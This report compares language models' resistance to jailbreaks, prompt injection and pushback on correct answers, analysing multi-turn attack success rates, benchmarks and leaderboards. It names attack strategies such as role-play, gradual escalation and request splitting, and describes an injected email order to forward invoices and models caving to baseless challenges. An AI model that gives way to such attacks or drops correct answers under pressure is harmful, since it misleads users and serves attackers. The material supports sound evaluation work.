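# Choosing a language model by its resistance to sustained manipulation

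## What single-turn and multi-turn tests of a model measure

Developers choosing a language model usually compare accuracy on public tests, price and speed. Adversarial robustness is a separate property that describes how well a model keeps to its intended behaviour when given deliberately hostile input. It matters wherever strangers can type into the application or the model reads documents that strangers wrote. Many published tests of it send the model one message and score the reply, but a real attacker can keep sending messages.

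### How a conversation reaches the model

By default, a chat model can use earlier messages in a conversation only if the current request includes them. Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning that the developer's software sends the full conversation with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise calls each request "independent and stateless". Both companies can store the conversation on their own servers, but this only saves the developer some work, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input.

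A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. If $u_1, u_2, \dots$ are the user's messages and $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the replies, then the model produces $r_n$ from the whole sequence $u_1, r_1, \dots, u_{n-1}, r_{n-1}, u_n$. A single-turn test examines only $r_1$ given $u_1$. From the second turn on, the model's input also includes anything it conceded in its first reply. The model may not have written the earlier replies in its input, because Anthropic lets developers write those "assistant" messages themselves.

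Models pick up patterns from their input, so a developer can teach one a format with a few examples, but they pick up bad patterns too. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to take a side on 56 contested claims, then planted the opposite view in the transcript. Fewer than 5% of responses departed from a model's usual side without the planted view, compared with 28% when it appeared as the model's own earlier reply and 18% when it appeared as the user's. On spatial-reasoning problems, a planted wrong answer cut accuracy by an average of 37% when it appeared as the model's own reply and 39% when it appeared as the user's suggestion. In smaller open models, the damage grew almost steadily as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

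Authorship made a difference for opinions but hardly any for the models' internal representations. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) found that two small models internally represented the same harmful reply as less harmful the more of the preceding conversation they received. Removing the labels that marked earlier replies as the model's own changed almost nothing. These results are based on five conversations. Most likely, the content of the transcript accounts for most of the effect, and the "assistant" label sometimes adds to it.

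Using a larger model does not obviously help. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors when they can see their own past errors, which it calls "self-conditioning", and that larger models without step-by-step reasoning do this too. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that this evidence is limited because it comes from planted histories, with no outside environment in which a mistake has lasting effects. Models also do not reliably recover when they notice an error. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), some models recovered after correctly judging an earlier draft to be wrong, but the performance of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, stayed badly degraded.

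Longer exchanges can shift a model further still. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%, but both changed which action they chose in about 40% of cases. A changed position on a moral dilemma is not necessarily a mistake, so these figures measure how readily the models change, not how often they fail. None of these experiments on opinions and errors involved a malicious user, who would try to cause such changes deliberately.

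### Three failures under one name

Rankings of "safety" or "security" often run together failures that have different causes and different victims.

One failure these tests measure is producing forbidden content. An input that causes this is called a jailbreak, and here the user is the attacker. For example, a chatbot refuses to write malware for a user but writes it after eight more harmless-looking messages.

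Another failure is abandoning a correct answer under pushback. This is usually measured by the capitulation rate, the share of initially correct answers that a model gives up. The user who pushes back may be sincere. For example, a student asks for the boiling point of ethanol, and the model correctly answers 78 °C. The student insists twice that it is 87 °C, without giving a reason, and the model agrees.

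The last is acting on an attacker's instructions. In a prompt injection, input that is often hidden in a document or web page replaces the developer's instructions with the attacker's. For example, an office assistant is asked to summarise the day's email, one message contains a hidden order to forward all invoices to an outside address, and the assistant forwards them. The user is the victim in such a case, and the attacker, as *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) notes, never takes a turn in the conversation.

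A model can do well on one test of resistance and poorly on another. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the same 18 models through several tests of agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but came second from last on InjecAgent, which plants hostile instructions in the material the agent reads. GPT-4.1-nano was first on InjecAgent and thirteenth on AgentHarm. A buyer who chose the top model on either test as the safest overall would have got one that ranked poorly on the other.

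AgentHarm's score counts how many steps of the harmful task the agent completed and gives no separate credit for refusing, so a weak model can look safe because it is unable to finish. Results were more similar where two tests targeted the same failure. AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test had a rank correlation of 0.72 after Wang and colleagues adjusted for the models' general knowledge. With only 19 models, the uncertainty is wide (0.17 to 0.97), and each model ran only once per test.

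### What the scores count

Single-turn accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly when each arrives alone, in a fresh conversation. The standard measure for attacks is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal; lower is better for the defender. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i), y\big)$$

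where $x_i$ is one of $N$ attacks, $f(x_i)$ is the model's reply, $y$ is the behaviour the attacker wants, and $c$ is a judge, the person or model that returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Each term in that formula depends on a choice the tester makes. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum length of the model's reply shifted ASR by up to 30% under the crude word-matching judges then in use. Stricter judging lowers ASR. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models, each from a different vendor, confirm it, on the grounds that a single judge reports too many successes. ASRs from different publishers are therefore seldom comparable, even for the same model.

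A model can also easily get a low ASR by refusing everything, because the formula doesn't count over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. R-Judge, a test in which models label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe, has a similar loophole. Wang and colleagues showed that answering "unsafe" every time beats five of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

An attacker can persist in two ways. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker stays within one conversation and adapts each message to the model's earlier replies, so the transcript builds up as described above. In repeated attempts, the attacker pursues the same goal but starts a new conversation each time, and the model does not remember the earlier ones. Repeated attempts can succeed because a model's replies vary and some wordings work better than others, but they cannot build on earlier concessions. A developer can hinder multi-turn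 attacks by limiting the length of a conversation, but this does not hinder repeated attempts.

The literature is inconsistent about which attacks count as multi-turn. PAIR is an automated method in which an attacking model refines its prompt over about twenty queries. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* lists it under multi-turn attacks, while *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses it as one of its automated single-turn baselines. This report classifies PAIR as repeated attempts because the attacker adapts between queries but the target receives a single prompt each time.

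### Model, endpoint or application

A score also depends on any software between the attacker and the model. Testers can run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own. They can reach most commercial models only through the vendor's endpoint, the online service that receives developers' requests. The vendor may add guardrails there, which are filters or checks outside the model that screen its inputs, outputs or actions. Anthropic's endpoint returns a refusal together with the policy category that triggered it. A tester who records a refusal cannot always tell whether the model's training or the surrounding software caused it, and the vendor can change that software without changing the model's name.

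The finished application adds the developer's own instructions, the tools and documents the model can reach, any further guardrails, and limits on what users can send. Li and colleagues distinguish an ordinary chat window, where the user can only type the next message, from direct access to the endpoint, where a user may be able to rewrite the model's earlier replies. An application that lets its users' software supply the conversation history gives attackers the second kind of access.

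What counts as failure also depends on the application. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a now-retired public ranking, notes that a companion app may permit romantic language that would be out of place elsewhere. Published rankings mostly cover bare models and endpoints rather than the applications that developers deploy.

### From single prompts to conversations

Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench in February 2024 to standardise testing, having counted at least nine incompatible methods in the field. HarmBench defined 510 harmful behaviours and compared 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. No attack or defence worked uniformly well, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Scale AI's ranking from the same period used 1,000 prompts written by professional testers, and kept to single turns "for the sake of evaluation simplicity". The top-ranked model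 gave 8 seriously harmful replies and the lowest-ranked gave 67. The margins of error of the top six models overlapped, so much of the order among them was not meaningful.

Multi-turn work began at almost the same time. In April 2024, *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, a gradual-escalation attack that succeeded at high rates against the leading chat systems of the day. That August, Li and colleagues had experienced human testers attack four defences built to resist jailbreaks. The testers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had reported single-digit attack success rates under automated single-turn attack. The number of turns does not explain the whole gap, because up to three people could try each goal afresh, for half an hour each, and patience is not the only difference between skilled humans and software.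 Still, about 92% of the successful attacks on HarmBench behaviours took more than one turn. Newer benchmarks compare the two formats more directly. *MultiBreak* (2026), for example, tests the same harmful goals in both and finds that conversations expose weaknesses that single prompts miss.

If the most capable model were also the most robust, one could choose a model by capability alone. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea. It combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks into a single score, using the dimension along which the models differed most, and correlated that score with results on a range of safety benchmarks. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A company can therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

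The results for robustness split in two. All figures are rank correlations across chat models, with safety scores arranged so that higher means safer.

| Test | Kind of attack | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | fixed set of misleading language questions | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | fixed set of altered sentences | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | fixed set, stronger alterations | 45.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | jailbreak | −31.4% |
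| TAP | jailbreak written by another model | −42.8% |
| GCG | jailbreak found by optimisation | −28.4% |

More capable models scored better on the older tests, but among the models of 2024, the more capable ones did somewhat worse on jailbreaks. They also did worse on a test of sycophancy, the habit of repeating the user's preferred answer (the correlation between capability and score was −66.8%). That result is relevant to whether a model abandons correct answers. Ren and colleagues call the jailbreak tests "dynamic", but the tests used ready-made attacks transferred from HarmBench and did not adapt them to the model's replies, so the jailbreak result does not directly cover multi-turn attacks.

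*PropensityBench* (2025), a later test of newer models, found almost no relation between capability and safety. It tests whether models choose dangerous actions when they have the means, and its safety results had a correlation of about 0.10 with the models' standing on LMArena, a popular ranking based on users' votes. Safety scores measured without an attacker can also mislead. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), most leading models had low violation rates until the testers applied jailbreaks, after which the rates differed widely between models. Capability rankings, and safety rankings made without an attacker, are therefore poor guides to robustness.

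### Who publishes the rankings

Several of the most visible rankings come from companies that sell protection. Cisco runs a public security leaderboard and has compared single-turn with multi-turn attacks on 15 commercial models. It concludes that protection has to move outside the model, and it intends its findings to inform its own product, Cisco AI Defense. F5, which also has a security leaderboard, and Lakera, the company behind the b3 benchmark for models inside agents, both sell guardrails.

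The results are still useful if read with care. A company that sells guardrails benefits when every model without them looks easy to break, but it has no obvious reason to favour one model over another unless it has a partnership with a developer. The order of the models in its ranking is therefore probably more trustworthy than their absolute scores.

Scale AI has a different interest, since it sells red teaming, which means attacking models to find their weaknesses, and the developers it ranks are potential customers. Benchmarking firms such as Artificial Analysis mainly compare capability, price and speed, and sell data and advice rather than defences. Among nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety led the work on both HarmBench and *Safetywashing*, and MLCommons, an industry consortium whose members include AI developers, publishes safety benchmarks. Academic groups also publish rankings,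 such as the 14-model leaderboard in *DeepSight* (2026), where low-ranked models sometimes excel on individual tests. State bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute have no product to sell, but they tend to publish studies of particular models and seldom provide a regularly updated table that a developer could use to choose a model.

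## How models rank when an attacker keeps pressing for forbidden content

Cisco, which runs one of the security leaderboards described above, has tested two groups of models with single-turn prompts and multi-turn attacks. In November 2025 it published results for eight open-weight models, and in May 2026 it published results for 15 closed models, which customers can reach only through a vendor's endpoint. The later study is more useful to most buyers because it covers newer commercial products from five large vendors.

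### Fifteen closed models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts (30,090 in all) and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. The attacks came from five strategy families: role-play, misdirection through ambiguous context, reframing a request after a refusal, splitting a request into innocent-looking parts, and gradual escalation. The forbidden material ranged from weapons and malware to pirated films and profanity, so not every successful attack was dangerous.

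Cisco added no guardrails or developer instructions when it tested the models. Some scores may still reflect cloud providers' filters as well as the model. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley warned when they launched Cisco's leaderboard that certain providers apply filters that customers cannot switch off.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
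| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.20% | +12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2–3.6% | 13.53% | +10 to +11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2–3.6% | 13.36% | +10 to +11 |
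| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ≈2.6% | 12.97% | ≈ +10 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | ≈9.6% | 12.61% | ≈ +3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | ≈9.6% | 12.18% | ≈ +3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

Most of these figures come from Conley and Chang, directly or by subtraction. The single-turn rate for Claude Opus 4.6 is from SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026). The three approximate rates are derived from combined scores on Cisco's leaderboard, which average a model's resistance to the two kinds of attack. Shvartsman reported those scores in March 2026 in *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard*. The ranges for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are those of the whole Claude family.

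The two orderings in these figures have a rank correlation of about 0.5, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Some of the figures are uncertain, but every order they allow gives a correlation between 0.47 and 0.51. Much of the disagreement comes from Nova 2 Lite, and leaving it out raises the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.71.

A buyer would probably use a single-turn test to draw up a shortlist, but the test works less well for this purpose. Among the nine models with a single-turn ASR below 10%, the correlation between the single-turn and multi-turn rankings lies between −0.05 and 0.15, so single-turn scores are practically useless for predicting which of these models will best resist a multi-turn attack. The sample is small, and several of the multi-turn rates are too close to rank, but the largest difference is clear. GPT-5.4 had a single-turn ASR of 2.74%,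 compared with about 9.6% for the cheaper Mini and Nano versions, yet it failed twice as often as they did under multi-turn attack.

Gemini 3 Pro shows a larger reversal. It looks safer than Nova 2 Lite in single-turn attacks, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 18.10% compared with 34.05%. In multi-turn attacks, its ASR is 73.35%, more than nine times Nova 2 Lite's 7.89%, which is the lowest of all the models. A developer who screened out models with a high single-turn ASR would therefore have discarded Nova 2 Lite.

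For an application open to long conversations, the figure to compare is the multi-turn attack success rate (ASR), not the size of the increase from the single-turn rate. Claude Opus 4.5's ASR rose fivefold, from 2.19% to 11.16%, while Gemini's rose fourfold. But Claude still had the second-lowest multi-turn rate, and its proportional increase was large mainly because its single-turn rate was the lowest of any model.

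The choice of model mattered far more than the attacker's choice of strategy. Averaged over all models, success rates ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play, but within every strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart. The subject of the request may matter too. Across all models, 61.33% of attacks about murder succeeded, compared with 3.70% of those about bomb threats. But each model faced only about five attacks per subject, too few to tell which model is weak on which subject.

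### Do the extra turns explain the gap?

*Proprietary Problems* was not designed to show that persistence caused the higher failure rates, and Conley and Chang call their approach comparative rather than causal. The wording of the paper's subtitle, that closed models "collapse under iterative pressure", nevertheless implies that persistence was the cause.

The study's single-turn and multi-turn tests used different attacks. Many of Cisco's single-turn techniques disguise text with codes or altered characters, while its multi-turn strategies are all conversational. A model might be good at spotting one kind of attack and bad at spotting the other, regardless of how many turns the attacker gets. Cisco's researchers also chose some prompts for their known high success rates, which may not have made both sets of prompts equally hard.

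The units also differ, because single-turn ASR is the share of prompts that succeed and multi-turn ASR is the share of attacks that succeed, with about 4.8 attacks per conversation. Conley and Chang do not state how many turns an attack could last. The totals are consistent with one attack per strategy on each of the 96 subjects Cisco lists. If so, someone who tried all five strategies on the same subject would succeed more often than the published rate suggests.

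Amazon's three Nova models had attack success rates 26 to 35 points lower under multi-turn attack than under single-turn attack. Extra turns cannot make the same attacker less successful at the same goal, because the attacker can always open with the best single-turn prompt and stop if it works. Differences between the two tests in prompts, goals or scoring must therefore have produced the drop, and they could also have produced part of the rises in other models.

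There is also a more general objection to multi-turn results, which is that a longer attack simply gives the attacker more chances. Suppose that each try at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is then

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its automated attack succeeds 35% of the time in a single turn and 86% over five turns, and attributes the improvement to the attacker's gradual steering of the conversation. But five single-turn attempts in fresh conversations could have done just as well. If each independently has a 35% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - (1 - 0.35)^5$, or about 88%.

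The formula's 88% is an upper bound because it assumes that every goal is equally hard. If attacks always succeeded on 35% of the goals and never on the rest, five tries would still yield only 35%. The true rate for five fresh tries is between these two figures, and finding it requires running them on the same goals with the same attacker.

A fixed number of extra tries cannot fully explain the difference between single-turn and multi-turn rates in Cisco's figures. By the formula, getting from GPT-5.4's single-turn rate to its multi-turn rate would take about ten independent tries, compared with about seven for Gemini 3 Pro, about five for Claude Opus 4.5, between one and two for GPT-5.4 Mini, and less than one for the Nova models. If multi-turn attacks only gave the attacker more tries, these numbers should be roughly similar. Either the models differ in how they handle a conversation, or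 the two prompt sets suit different models, and Cisco's data are not enough to tell which.

Other experiments vary one factor at a time. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the attacker was a language model that could learn from earlier replies, while the defending models received each message as a new conversation. The attacker's success rate rose from 0–1% on the first message to 8.3–19.0% over 15 rounds. The accumulated conversation can't explain any of that increase, because the defenders never received it. Repetition alone could explain a good part of it, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time.

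*M2S* (2025) removed the conversation differently, by condensing multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts. For many models, these prompts worked as well as the original conversations or better. So the content of a long exchange can work on a model that took no part in it, which agrees with the evidence above that a transcript's content matters more than who wrote it. The conversation is still relevant, though, because the condensed prompts were built from conversations that someone had already worked out turn by turn.

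Some evidence suggests a real difference between single prompts and conversations. *MultiBreak* found that conversations exposed more weaknesses than single prompts on the same harmful goals. It allowed one try in each format, so repeated attempts do not explain the result. But a separate tool wrote the single-turn prompts, and the difference may partly reflect that tool's quality. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that some models were weaker against single prompts and others against conversations. It ran each prompt only once and acknowledges that chance could have affected the size of the gaps, though probably not all of them.

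*MT-JailBench* (2026) explains that the question has been hard to settle because most multi-turn attacks come as complete packages, so a higher success rate may reflect better-written prompts, better decisions about when to change direction, or simply more allowed attempts. On the evidence so far, more attempts and the chance to learn from refusals clearly help an attacker, and together they probably explain much of the published gap. It is still uncertain how much the shared conversation adds for jailbreaks.

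This uncertainty is tolerable when choosing a model, because a real attacker can combine all of these advantages and a multi-turn test includes them. It matters more when choosing defences. For example, limiting conversation length helps only to the extent that the conversation itself weakens the model.

### Open-weight models and the priorities of their developers

Cisco's earlier study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), used a similar design on the eight open-weight models. Each model received 1,024 single-turn prompts, plus multi-turn attacks from the same five strategy families. One language model acted as the attacker and another judged the results.

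| Model | Developer | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | Mistral | 21.97% | 92.78% | +70.81 |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | Meta | 16.70% | 87.02% | +70.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.70% | 86.18% | +73.48 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.07% | 79.65% | +61.58 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.35% | 54.20% | +47.85 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI | 7.42% | 48.36% | +40.94 |
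| GPT-OSS-20b | OpenAI | 6.35% | 39.66% | +33.32 |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | Google | 15.33% | 25.86% | +10.53 |

Every model failed more often under multi-turn attack, and the average attack success rate rose from 13% to 64%. Chang and colleagues describe the multi-turn rates as two to ten times the single-turn rates, but the ratios in their table run from 1.7 for Gemma to 8.5 for Phi-4. The single-turn and multi-turn rankings agree somewhat better than in the later study, with a rank correlation of 0.62. Again, one model causes much of the disagreement. Gemma ranked fifth in resistance to single-turn prompts but first against multi-turn attacks, and without it the correlation is about 0.83.

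The attacker's strategy again mattered less than the model. Mistral Large-2 gave way to 89% to 95% of attacks, depending on the strategy, while Gemma gave way to at most 33%.

Chang and colleagues attribute the gaps to what each laboratory set out to build. Meta tells developers that they are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case", and Mistral acknowledges that Large-2 has no moderation mechanisms. Chang and colleagues say the technical reports from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not address safety or security. Models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek all had gaps of more than 60 points. Google and OpenAI, which described more safety work, had the smallest gaps. Cisco repeated the explanation in its summary of the May 2026 study, saying that laboratories whose public communications emphasise capability tended to have wider gaps.

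A company's general attitude to safety may plausibly explain the gaps among the open-weight models, but the evidence is limited to eight models and the researchers' own reading of company documents. It explains the closed models less well. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the widest gap of all 15 models, although Google's safety work was supposed to explain Gemma's narrow one. The gap was also about 22 points for GPT-5.4 but 3 for GPT-5.4 Mini, a difference that one company's attitude to safety cannot easily explain.

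Another possible explanation for Gemma's result is that it resisted long attacks partly because it could not follow them or could not write a harmful answer good enough for the judge to count. With one billion parameters, it is by far the smallest model in the group, and it did not refuse single-turn prompts especially well. Chang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The vendor's name gives some indication of how well a model resists. All five Claude models in the May study had multi-turn ASRs between 11% and 17%. But the results for Google and OpenAI suggest a buyer should look up the exact model rather than assume it performs like others from the same company.

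### An automated attack on ten models

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) reports much higher success rates from an independent replication of an attack called TEMPEST. TEMPEST is software that pursues a goal through several conversations at once, drops the unpromising ones and stops when one succeeds. Its developers reported success rates of 97% to 100% on three models from OpenAI and Meta. The replication tested ten newer models from eight vendors, with the same 100 harmful goals for each.

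| Model | Total parameters | ASR | Messages sent to the model, per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 100% | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 100% | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 billion | 99% | 7.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 357 billion | 99% | 24.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 97% | 12.7 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 671 billion | 96% | 33.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 billion | 78% | 80.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117 billion | 73% | 79.7 |
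| MiniMax M2 | 230 billion | 55% | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 42% | 28.0 |

Model size did not predict resistance. The rank correlation between parameter count and attack success rate was −0.12, too weak to distinguish from chance with ten models. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model failed on every goal, which is further evidence that Google's approach to safety does not explain the one-billion-parameter version's good result.

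TEMPEST is a multi-turn attack, but it rarely needed more than one turn against the weakest models. Every successful attack on Mistral Large 3 took a single message, and those on Gemma averaged 1.1 turns. The "multi-turn" ASR for these models is in effect a single-turn ASR obtained with very good prompts. Other models required a much longer search, including GLM-4.6 and Cogito 2.1, although the attack eventually succeeded against those two on almost every goal. Because that search ran through many separate conversations, the ASRs of these models reflect repeated attempts as well as multi-turn pressure.

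The resistant models also faced different amounts of pressure. GPT-OSS 20B received about 80 messages per goal, while Kimi K2 Thinking received 28. A model that refuses flatly may receive fewer messages because the software ends its conversations sooner, and that would be a strength. But the table does not show how Kimi K2 Thinking would have done after 80 messages, and its lead over the GPT-OSS models might have been smaller.

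Young used DeepSeek V3.1 to write the attacks and to judge whether they succeeded, and it was also one of the ten targets. A separate safety model checked 500 of the conversations, and its verdicts matched DeepSeek's on 78.8% of them. In most of the mismatches, DeepSeek had labeled the attack a success and the safety model had not, so the true attack success rates are probably somewhat lower. That would not change the main division between the six models measured at 96% or above and the four well below.

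Two models appear in both Young's study and Cisco's test of open-weight models. DeepSeek V3.1 had a multi-turn ASR of 79.65% in Cisco's study and 99% in Young's, while GPT-OSS 20B had 39.66% and 78%. Both studies found GPT-OSS 20B more resistant, but its ASR nearly doubled under Young's more persistent attacker. A published ASR therefore applies only to the attacker and attack budget tested, and other attackers might achieve a higher rate. Persistent attacks also require little money. Young estimates that the whole study cost about $2,400, or $2.40 for each goal on each model.

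### Reasoning mode

Conley and Chang tested Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 88.30% of the time with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on. The success rate of single-turn attacks also fell, from 34.15% to 23.98%.

This comparison is cleaner than most in the study because the attacks and scoring stayed the same, so the objections about mismatched prompt sets don't apply. But it covers only one model, Grok, which still had the third-highest multi-turn attack success rate in the table with reasoning on.

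Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 showed a similar pattern in Young's results, with an ASR of 97% for the standard version and 42% for the Thinking version. Young attributes the difference to reasoning alone, since the two share an architecture. But Moonshot released them with separate weights, so differences in training may explain part of it. Cogito 2.1, which Young also classes as a reasoning model, failed on 96% of the goals.

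Earlier research is divided. Young cites work in which large reasoning models became safer with reasoning switched off, and an attack on a model's visible reasoning that cut the model's refusal rate from 98% to below 2%. Young suggests that reasoning helps a model recognise an ordinary manipulative conversation but gives attackers another target if they can see or influence it. This explanation would fit both sets of results, though nobody has tested it across many models. A developer considering a model with a reasoning switch should treat the two settings as separate candidates and check which one a published score refers to.

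### Newer models

Cisco's live leaderboard has grown to more than 100 models, including several newer than those in the May study, such as Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Anthropic held eight of the top ten places when the leaderboard launched in March 2026, with Claude Opus 4.5 first. Two small Mistral models were last.

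The leaderboard ranks models by a combined score that gives equal weight to single-turn and multi-turn resistance. The multi-turn figure is more useful to a buyer worried about persistent attackers. By the rates in the May study, GPT-5.4 has a combined score of 86.3, which is in Cisco's "Excellent" band, even though one in four multi-turn attacks on it succeeded. Nova 2 Lite scores 79.0, which is only "Good", although it had the best multi-turn result of the 15 models.

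*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, covers some more recent models and estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no method that worked universally for less than an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both broke, and the costs for the four models differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Cisco's leaderboard includes only Grok 4.5 of these four, but the division between vendors resembles the one in Cisco's May study, where Grok and Gemini also did much worse than the Claude and GPT models. A developer can also relate a price to a real threat more easily than a percentage, by asking whether anyone would spend that much to attack the application.

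None of these rankings measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 2026) introduced an index that gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. It combines four public tests with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. A developer can use it to check whether a model with a low attack success rate would still be useful to ordinary customers.

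## How much accuracy survives repeated pushback

A model that reliably refuses forbidden requests may still give up a correct answer when a user disputes it. Answer-stability tests measure this. The tester asks questions with known answers, then challenges each correct answer with doubt, contradiction, a claim of authority or a counter-argument, often over several turns. The challenges contain no evidence against the answer, so the model has no good reason to change it.

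*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that in 2023, simply asking "are you sure?" led ten models to change 46% of their answers on average. Developers have since replaced those models, but the successors still differ widely in how often they change answers when questioned.

### Accuracy after pressure

The capitulation rate alone does not tell a developer how often users will end up with a correct answer. That also depends on how many answers were right to begin with and on how many wrong answers the pushback repairs. If $A$ is the initial accuracy, $c$ the capitulation rate and $r$ the rate at which wrong answers get corrected, then

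$$\text{accuracy after pressure} = A(1-c) + (1-A)r$$

Suppose two models each correct 5% of their wrong answers. The first starts at 90% accuracy and has a capitulation rate of 30%, meaning it gives up 30% of its right answers. It ends at 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.635. The second starts at 82% and has a capitulation rate of 5%, so it ends at 0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.788. The first model starts 8 points ahead and finishes about 15 points behind. It would have to cut its capitulation rate to about 13% to match the second model's final accuracy.

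This assumes that users challenge every answer. If they challenge only some, regardless of whether the answers are right, the more accurate model stays ahead until they challenge about 34% of them. Students might well challenge a homework tutor that often, but users of a tool that drafts product descriptions probably wouldn't.

Pushback can also raise accuracy. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, rearranges the formula to show that this happens exactly when $A < r/(r+c)$. Lee challenged four small open models once each, and the correction rate $r$ depended heavily on how much the model could write before answering again. With at most 96 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A developer who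 caps reply length to save money may therefore be preventing corrections.

An $r$ of 0.05 is low by this standard, but raising it to 0.43 for both models in the example would not change their order. Model size also seems to matter. In Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, changed right answers to wrong ones at five times the rate at which it corrected wrong answers. The ratio was 0.7 for the 14-billion-parameter version.

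### Eight challenges to nine reasoning models

*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine models that reason before answering on 700 multiple-choice questions, with the older GPT-4o as a baseline. After each correct answer, a simulated user challenged the model in eight ways, one per turn and in random order: asking whether it was sure, disagreeing, proposing a specific wrong answer, expressing hurt, being rude, claiming expertise, citing majority opinion, and pretending that the model had already accepted the wrong answer.

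| Model | Initial accuracy | Right answers kept, average over eight turns | Right answers abandoned at least once | Initial accuracy × share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 | 92.4% | 97.1% | 14% | 89.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 91.4% | 96.5% | 16% | 88.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7% | 98.5% | 5% | 87.4% |
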